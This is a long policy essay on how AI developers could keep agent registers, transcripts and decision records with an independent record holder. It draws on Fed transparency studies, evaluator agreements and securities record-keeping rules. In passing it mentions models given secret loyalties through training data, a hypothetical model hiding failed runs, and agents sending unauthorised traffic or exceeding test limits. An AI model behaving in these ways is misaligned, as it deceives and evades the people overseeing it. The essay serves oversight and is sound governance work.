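An AI agent may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a register of every running agent. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, and only the permissions that purpose requires. It would stop on a set date unless somebody renewed it. The model in the invented case might be listed as "Carol Webb; schedules jobs on the main cluster; may start, pause and delete jobs; expires 12 June".

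Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running on their systems. Only a fifth had a set way to shut down agents they no longer needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the figures are rough because the survey was run for a company that sells control tools.

Investigators can compare the register with the transcripts. A session from an unregistered agent needs explaining. Agents also start other agents, so the log should identify the parent of each session, which Kainan and Hershman's format allows. Investigators could then follow a chain of sessions back to a registered agent and its owner.

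### Everything, or selected events?

Text is cheap to store, even at the scale of a leading developer. The estimate below starts from the top of the range that Pistillo and colleagues gave for Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The other inputs are rough assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 million a week | 5.2 billion a year |
| Raw text | 200 kilobytes a session, or about 33,000 words | 1,040 terabytes a year |
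| Compression | To a quarter of the original size | 260 terabytes |
| Safety copies | Three copies in different places | 780 terabytes |
| Cost | $20 per terabyte per month | About $187,000 to hold one year's sessions for a year |

The average session length is the least certain figure. If sessions were ten times as long, the cost would be about $1.9 million, still very little for a company that trains such models. The log should store each new piece of text only once. An agent typically rereads its whole history at every step, so a log that saved each full input would store the same text repeatedly and could cost far more. In such a log, a session that grew to 200 kilobytes in 50 equal steps would take up about 5 megabytes.

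Fingerprints take up much less space. A year's worth, at 32 bytes each, would come to about 166 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Model weights are larger. One saved copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. But the data used late in training can be small. Lamerton and Roger gave a model a secret loyalty using about 60,000 conversations, which would take up about 240 megabytes at 4 kilobytes each. A developer could easily keep every dataset of that kind in full.

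The better arguments for recording less are about privacy, secrecy and theft. One reason to record more is that whoever selects the events can leave out an important one. Another is that some abuses look ordinary in any single session. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They recommend a longer initial period for agents that do riskier work.

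A month is too short for that initial period. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Deleting the logs after 30 days would have removed the earliest evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

A sensible schedule might keep logs of ordinary sessions for two years, or longer where the law requires it. Logs of sessions that changed training data, weights, access rules or safety limits should be kept for as long as the resulting model, or any successor it helped to build, is in use, which could be indefinitely. Decision records are small enough to keep permanently.

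### Who writes the entry, and what stays out

Each person should write their own part of an entry. If Webb summarised Lind's warning, "the model has hidden two failed runs" might become "concerns about timing". Somebody outside Webb's line of management should check that the entry has every part before filing it. An AI system could assemble the draft, as long as it isn't the model the decision is about.

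Staff messages raise the greatest privacy concerns. People write to colleagues about illness, pay and each other, and few of those messages would help an investigation into the misuse of AI. The archive could cover work channels used for research, deployment and security, and leave out personnel files and medical matters. Staff should know which channels it covers. An executive could still move a sensitive discussion into an excluded channel, so the developer should at least record each change to the list of covered channels.

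Legal advice needs different treatment, because companies have good reasons to let staff speak frankly to lawyers. The developer could withhold the text but record that somebody sought advice, when, and on which decision. It should also keep the underlying facts separate from the advice, so that a test result doesn't disappear from the archive because somebody copied a lawyer into the email.

Trade secrets can go into a sealed record, with a stated reason and period for keeping them out of any summary. A decision record may be dangerous even without trade secrets, since it can describe an unrepaired weakness. An attacker could learn from Webb's entry that the company's monitoring had missed something. That is a reason to delay publishing the details, but the developer should still make the record.

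### How recording changes what people say

The US Federal Reserve provides some of the best evidence on what happens when officials learn that others will read their discussions. The committee that sets interest rates had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993 most of them learned that transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones.

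*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the four years on either side of that discovery. In the part of the meeting where members debated policy, each member spoke about 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The meetings had become more scripted, with less back-and-forth.

Some of this difference could have other causes, because the economy also changed and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy and the same editors, but newcomers have more reputation to build. After the change, newcomers brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance.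 In the policy debate, newcomers interjected less and used less dissenting language.

Yet newcomers also gained influence, because other committee members, especially the chairman, Alan Greenspan, took up their topics more often. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit from better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. They didn't measure whether the committee set better interest rates.

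*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) also found that publication changed members' incentives to dissent. But members who stop dissenting in recorded meetings may still dissent elsewhere. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) argues that the real debate moved to informal gatherings before the meetings. It compares 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 afterwards. Spoken dissents fell from 48 to 27, and dissenting votes from 35 to 13, even though the committee changed interest rates more often in the later period (ten times, up from five).

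Spoken dissents fell much more steeply among the governors, who work together in Washington, dropping from 17 to 5, while those of the regional bank presidents dropped from 31 to 22. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, described lively exchanges at a board meeting the day before the official one, which the presidents did not attend. This fits the idea that debate moved to earlier meetings, but the numbers are small and the board's membership was changing. The earlier meetings also can't explain everything, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the presidents.

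An AI developer should expect similar behaviour. Executives could settle a question by phone or on a private messaging app, then write the log entry with later readers in mind. In Swank and colleagues' model, publishing the formal debate can be worse than keeping it closed if only some members attend the informal debate beforehand, because the decision may then draw on less information. At a developer, the phone call might not include an engineer who has a warning to give.

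The Fed's experience doesn't transfer exactly. Its members knew that the public would read their words in five years, whereas investigators might never open a sealed archive, which should make staff less guarded. But an opened archive could lead to dismissal or prosecution, which is worse than being embarrassed by an old transcript.

The Fed is reconsidering the balance. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, before becoming the Fed's chair this year, complained in a book interview that the tape recorder "still looms large" there. American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reports that after the June meeting Warsh was open to changing how the Fed communicates but declined to say which practices should go. In a 2014 review for the Bank of England, he recommended publishing delayed transcripts of the second day of its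 policy meetings but not the first. Kathleen Hays, who writes a newsletter on central banks, says this was meant to protect candid debate and that the Bank accepted the plan.

A developer could draw a similar line by leaving early discussion unrecorded and requiring a full entry for the decision. To keep the decision itself from moving off the record, it could require the entry before anyone acts, so that its systems would give a model new access only after someone supplied the number of a filed entry. Webb could still decide in a corridor, but she would need a written record to carry out the decision. The developer could also have a standing rule that an instruction on a private phone doesn't authorise anything, which would give staff a reason to ask for it in writing.

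To prevent anyone from backdating an objection, Lind's should go to the record holder when Lind sends it, without waiting for Webb to complete the entry. The holder would then have its own evidence of when Lind objected, and a later check could show whether an entry had gone missing.

Instructions to AI systems are harder to keep off the record than conversations between people. Two executives can talk in a car park, but a model acts only on the input it receives, and the system that runs it can save all of that input. A developer can therefore keep complete records of its AI systems while letting its staff discuss some ideas off the record.

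## Choosing the record holder and paying for it

No outside organisation is publicly known to keep an AI developer's internal records, so whoever sets up an archive will have to adapt an existing organisation or create a new one. The candidates are nonprofit evaluators such as METR, accounting and consulting firms, a government agency, a legislature or court, a commercial escrow agent, and a new body that several developers fund together.

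Any record holder would have to be independent of the developer, protect the records from theft, and last for as long as the records matter, which could be decades. How much the holder needs to know about AI depends on the form of custody. To store fingerprints or sealed files, it needs good security engineers. If it reads the files, it needs people who can spot a suspicious change to a training run, and most of them probably work for the developers.

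The deals that Anthropic and OpenAI made with evaluators between September and November 2026 are the best evidence of how developers choose outside parties and what they will concede to them. These deals cover evaluation, but a record holder would have to negotiate many of the same terms.

### Whom the developers chose

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks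 Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

In October Anthropic added METR and described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which gives it similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by Channel NewsAsia.

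OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table sets out what the developers have agreed with each evaluator.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines, and for how long | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Models, safeguards and alignment, under a five-year investment plan | Less than METR can; the partnership is at an early stage |
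| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with six staff | Its findings, after limited redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, with six staff for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
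| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second assessment awaits agreement | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks and perhaps eight more in 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

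These terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that nobody from the four organisations can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

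OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including past incidents, but got to assess only one training run. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

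A record holder that accepted similar terms would receive an archive with large gaps. The engineer's warning in the invented case was a workplace message to an executive, so assessors without access to Slack would probably never have seen it.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". On October 5, both companies were still privately asking for strict control over publication, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer would carry its secrets to another.

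Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

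Developers have legitimate secrets, and some of them are also evidence of risk. When METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, the company removed details of what was driving the speedup. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

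Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their judgements were influenced by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. METR took no payment for that work, but its need for future access still created some pressure.

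A record holder has less to publish than an evaluator, so its terms should be easier to settle. It mainly needs the right to announce, without the developer's permission, three things that reveal no trade secrets: that records have stopped arriving, that a file no longer matches its fingerprint, and that the developer has refused a request.

One measure under discussion in the talks would stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An archive that serves several developers might then need a separate team for each, which would cost more and make it harder to notice the same abuse at two companies.

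### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The case matters to anyone designing an archive because it concerns who decides how employees may deal with outsiders.

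The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 the news site The Information described a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model, and within weeks the company was looking for the source. Its security staff suspected the three researchers of revealing secret model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on the private messaging app Signal to delete automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source.

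OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once. In its October 9 statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but does not explain what it was. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

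The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and call the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had first removed the company's secrets from the proposal. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email as its reason, although she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

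In a joint letter, the three said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping the promise to embed outside auditors.

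The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right. OpenAI may have had good evidence of a leak that it can't publish, and a company is entitled to protect its designs. But even by its own account, OpenAI decided which channels staff could use with outsiders, sent its own security team to investigate, and then dismissed the person METR had been working through. Other employees will have noticed, whatever the real reason for the dismissal was. The deleted chats might have settled part of the dispute.

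In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes the researchers' request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An archive would need such rules from the start. They should name the approved channels and bar punishment for using them. Records should reach the archive automatically, so that no employee has to choose to send them. The developer should also have to tell the holder when it dismisses or reassigns anyone who deals with the archive, and the holder should be free to ask that person why.

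### Tests of independence

More than a hundred AI researchers signed a public letter in September that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, and the number later passed 200. They think no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, and that an evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with these companies or accept payment that depends on its findings. These are good conditions for a record holder too, but they don't cover who appoints it or who can remove it.

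**Who appoints the holder?** Anthropic and OpenAI chose every organisation in the table above. They chose some critical and capable groups, but a company that can choose its evaluators can avoid any it expects to be difficult. For a record holder, the developer could propose candidates and leave the decision to people who don't work for it, such as a panel nominated by universities, courts and professional bodies.

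METR is funded by donations and doesn't charge for evaluations. But developers give it access to models and free use of them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

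A developer that dislikes an evaluator on a four-month contract can decline to renew it. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". A record holder should have a term of perhaps ten years, and the developer should have to prove misconduct to a neutral party before ending it early. However the term ends, the holder should keep its copies or pass them to a successor that the developer didn't choose.

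**What other business do the parties share?** Accenture does worst on this question. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Tom's Guide compares the joint group with the letter's condition on other business, and it is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition. Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent, for example by having no shares in the developer or funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A strict application of that standard would exclude Faculty as well.

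Ownership can create the same problem, because founders who hope to sell their company to a developer have a reason to keep that developer happy. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the standard cautionary example. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. In October 2001, as US regulators began to investigate, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A record holder with too much to lose from a client's disgrace could likewise destroy its copy of the logs. Andersen collapsed within a year, though it was 89 years old and one of the world's five largest accounting firms, so neither age nor size guarantees that a holder will last.

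### Paying from a pool

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to oversee auditors. The board gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies, so none of them can cut the board's income by refusing to pay.

An archive could use a similar arrangement. Each developer would pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, perhaps based on how much computing power it uses, and a board that the developers don't control would spend the money. Anthropic says that funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent.

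The costs are small by the industry's standards. The estimate below is for an archive serving five developers. It uses the storage cost from the previous section and assumes each developer produces as much text as Anthropic's main platform.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 45 people at $300,000 each | $13.5 million |
| Security testing, insurance and premises | Rough allowance | $4.5 million |
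| Storage | Two years of ordinary sessions from each developer | $1.9 million |
| Total | | About $20 million |

Anthropic's share of its planned investment with Accenture is at least $200 million a year, ten times this budget. The budget would still be substantial for a nonprofit. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). That $71 million would fund an archive for about three and a half years if METR spent it on nothing else. METR also has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it would have to nearly double in size or give up its other work.

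A pool still needs protection against developers leaving. If the largest contributor paid 40% and withdrew, the archive would lose $8 million a year. A reserve of two years' budget, or $40 million, would cover that gap for five years. An endowment of $500 million, half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest with Accenture, would be safer. At a spending rate of 4%, it would fund the archive indefinitely, and developers could not threaten to stop paying because they would already have paid.

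Pooling is much better at stopping pressure from one developer than from all of them. Five companies that dislike close reading of their files could agree to keep the budget low. They could also ask for seats on the board in return for their money, which the researchers' letter rules out. A law could set both the fee and the appointments. Andrew Freedman's policy nonprofit, Fathom, helped draft a federal bill on licensed evaluators. He thinks that without government oversight, evaluators may come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

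### Should a government hold the records?

An executive agency has several strengths as a record holder. Taxpayers fund it, it can use secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and a law can give it the power to demand records. It would also have a strong reason to look for AI models that are secretly loyal to a company's chief executive, since they would threaten the government.

A government agency would have much less reason to look for AI that is loyal to the head of that government. The agency's leaders owe their jobs to the person the evidence would incriminate. An official who found such evidence would have to report it to superiors who may be involved or may welcome the loyalty, and would lose nothing by not finding it. Senior officials make up much of Dave Banerjee's short list of likely beneficiaries of AI loyalty, so an agency that was the only holder of the logs would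 be weakest against some of the gravest abuses.

Formal protections may not be enough. Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside US agencies, and the law requires the president to give Congress notice and reasons before removing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

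The current administration doesn't seem to want the job either. Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", and the accord he signed with them in September lets each company choose its evaluator.

A record holder within the legislature would be further from the executive's control. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. A similar office could keep AI developers' logs. It would be less independent when the president's party controls Congress, though a 15-year term outlasts most majorities. It would also have to recruit AI specialists on public salaries.

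A court is better placed to decide disputes about an archive than to run one. Courts have long experience of keeping sealed evidence, and judges are hard to dismiss. But a court normally acts only when somebody brings a case, and it has no staff to receive millions of files a week or to notice that some are missing. Court computers are also not especially safe. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary said it was strengthening protection for sensitive documents after sophisticated and persistent attacks on its case management system.

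### Escrow agents

An escrow agent is a neutral company that keeps something valuable for two parties and releases it under conditions they have agreed on. Businesses already use escrow agents for software. The supplier deposits its source code, and the customer receives the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. Sealed custody is quite close to this arrangement, with encrypted decision records in place of the source code and a trigger in place of the bankruptcy.

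An escrow agent's neutrality depends on its contract. If the developer is the only customer, the two can amend the contract whenever they like, including the clause on destroying files, so a third party has to sign too, with the power to refuse changes. The agent also has no particular reason to ask why one month's files are smaller than the previous month's. If the agent is sold, the contract should let the third party move the records elsewhere, particularly if the buyer does business with an AI developer.

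### How much the holder should be able to check

The skill a holder needs depends on how much confidence people want from the archive. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and consider the company as a whole. The paper treats this second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels move towards continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

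OpenAI's pilots look closest to the lowest level, since they last for weeks or months and cover agreed claims about selected models. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to the second level because it includes the company's practices. Continuous checking needs a continuous supply of records that the company can't take back. An archive would provide that supply, but it wouldn't raise the level by itself, because somebody still has to analyse the files.

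Few organisations could analyse the logs today. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says that few outside groups can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The science is immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, calls the testing of complex systems "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But storing encrypted files is a much older skill, so a shortage of evaluators is no reason to delay sealed custody.

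Separating storage from testing also has a security benefit. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. A holder that only stores sealed records doesn't have to run the developer's models, so it avoids this risk.

### Comparing the candidates

A jointly funded body looks like the best holder of sealed records, provided the developers can't choose its board. It could hire an escrow agent to run the storage and ask evaluators to read any records that a trigger unseals. Nobody has built such a body yet, and writing its charter could take years. In the meantime, METR or a similar nonprofit could start by holding fingerprints of the records, which would cost little.

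| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Security | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator | Good if it takes no fees, but it needs developers' goodwill for access | High, including for reading AI records | Used to confidential files, but a full archive would attract stronger attackers | Depends on donors and a small staff |
| Accounting or consulting firm | Poor if it has other business with the developer | Strong on procedure; some have AI specialists | Used to clients' secrets, but must keep rival clients' files apart | Usually good, though Andersen collapsed within a year |
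| Executive agency | Good against company leaders, poor against the head of government | Varies; has to compete with developers for staff | Can use classified facilities | Long-lived, but its priorities change with the government |
| Legislature or court | Better against the executive; a legislature's depends on who controls it | Little AI expertise | Courts already face serious attacks | Very good |
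| Commercial escrow agent | Only as good as the contract | Enough for fingerprints and sealed files | Storage is its main business | A buyer could take it over |
| Jointly funded body | Good if developers don't control its board | Has to recruit from nothing | Untested | Good with an endowment or compulsory fees |

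## The legal basis for keeping and producing records

The developer must have a legal duty to make the records and send copies to the record holder. The holder must have a legal right to produce those copies for an investigator even if the developer objects. The developer must also face legal consequences for gaps in the records.

In the invented case, Carol Webb could exploit the lack of any one of these. If there were no duty to record, Webb could answer Jonas Lind's warning in a corridor and leave nothing to copy. If there were no duty to send copies, the warning would exist only on servers that Webb controls. If the holder had a copy but no right to produce it, the company could threaten to sue for breach of confidence as soon as a regulator asked to see it. And if gaps had no consequences, Webb could leave the whole messaging channel out of the feed.

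General US law does only a little to make AI developers preserve their logs. Since 2002, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation has faced up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors must prove that intent, and a company that purges its prompt logs every 30 days under a standing policy usually has an innocent explanation. A court can order a company to preserve its logs, but normally only after somebody has sued.

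### The outside party in the brokers' rule

The closest existing model is Rule 17a-4, which has governed the records of US stockbrokers since 1948. The current text, in the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep all communications about their business, including memos between their own offices, for at least three years. They must keep some core records for six years, and their minute books for as long as the firm or any successor exists. They must also promptly give regulators any of these records on request.

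Electronic storage adds a difficulty, because a regulator may be unable to get into a system that only the firm's staff know how to use. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) describes how the rule used to deal with this:

1. The broker gave an unaffiliated company access to its electronic storage and the ability to download records from it.
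2. That company signed a promise to help regulators get the records, and filed it with the body that examines the broker.
3. If the broker failed to produce a record in readable form, the regulators gave it reasonable notice and could then have the outside company download the record.

The outside company made its promise to the regulators, so a broker could not tell it to refuse. The outside company did not need its own copy of the files, which stayed in the broker's storage. To prevent tampering, a separate requirement made the broker use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase.

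Brokers objected that technology had made the arrangement outdated. They also said that letting an outsider into systems full of client information "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". In November 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to drop the outside party and have a senior officer of the broker make the promise.

Some companies defended the old arrangement. NCC Group argued that an independent route to the records gave brokers a clear incentive to cooperate from the start, presumably because refusing would gain them little. Another company, 17a-4 LLC, said the real value came from its regular meetings with clients' compliance and IT staff, which covered how clients stored their records and which ones they were legally required to keep. The company sells this service, but its point is plausible, because an outsider who visits regularly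 may notice a problem long before a regulator asks for anything.

The brokers' trade association, SIFMA, didn't like the proposed replacement either. It said nobody could expect a senior person at a large firm to have every password and know everywhere records might be. The SEC compromised in 2022, and a broker may now choose either an unaffiliated outsider or one of its own executives. The executive may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists, but remains responsible for producing the records.

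The 2022 amendments also gave brokers an alternative to unerasable storage. They may use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, as long as it can re-create the original record.

Another part of the rule covers outside companies that store a broker's records. Such a company must promise the SEC that staff may examine the records during business hours and receive complete copies. It must also acknowledge that the records belong to the broker and promise to surrender them promptly if the broker asks. Cloud companies said they couldn't promise to produce records that the broker controls. Since the amendments, they may instead promise to help, and not to impede, the SEC or a trustee winding up a failed broker. They may do this only if the broker can access the records without their help.

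### What carries over to AI developers

Several features of the rule would suit an AI archive. It covers internal messages, so if Webb ran a brokerage, the firm would have to keep Lind's warning. The outside party makes its promise before anyone knows which record will matter. A broker can't escape its own duties by hiring someone else to store the files. A firm that stops trading must still preserve its records for the rest of the required period.

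In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms for failing to keep private messages in which their staff had discussed business. An AI developer whose executives make decisions on a private messaging app would have the same gap in its records, but no comparable regulator to penalize it.

Other parts of the rule would defeat the purpose of an archive. The executive option makes sense if regulators mainly worry that a firm will be disorganised or slow, but an archive has to work even when the executives are the suspects, and Webb might be the one who signed the promise. The clause on surrendering records is also unsuitable, because a developer could ask for everything back on the day an investigation began.

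The rule also depends on a regulator that already has power over the industry. Brokers must register with the SEC, whose staff can inspect their records. In most places an AI developer needs no licence, and no agency has similar access to its internal files. Until an agency has that access, the record holder would have to make its promise to somebody else, such as the independent panel that appoints it.

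Financial regulators have another advantage because trades have two sides. If the seller's broker alters its record of a sale, the buyer's broker still has its own, and US regulators also collect trade records in a central database. When an AI agent changes a training file at a developer, nobody outside the company has a matching record.

The brokers' complaint about security is stronger for AI developers, because rivals and foreign states are eager to read their files. But it applies mainly to the kind of access the old rule required, which let an outsider enter a live system. A holder of sealed records only receives copies, so it doesn't need access to the developer's network.

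### What AI laws require now

AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to keep certain documents themselves, publish summaries and report serious incidents. None yet requires a developer to deposit its transcripts or decision records with an outside party.

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The rules concern particular uses of AI and would not generally cover agents that write code or train models inside a developer.

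The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers of the riskiest models should also keep track of their key decisions on assessing and reducing those risks, so that they can show the Office what they did. This is the nearest thing in AI regulation to a decision record, but it is kept by the developer rather than an outside party. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the code also requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time.

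California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish reports on new models and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may redact these documents but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement doesn't cover the messages in which staff argued about what to put in the documents.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to undergo an annual independent audit and show state officials unredacted safety documents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which omits the audit, in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must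 report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. They must also send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The New York office may be able to go further without a new law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the office may consider additional reporting requirements and that fees on large developers will fund it. The office could perhaps require developers to report how long they keep their logs and who can delete them. Ordering developers to deposit copies with a third party would probably exceed that power.

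Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, they must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's safety requirements, including their own published frameworks. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

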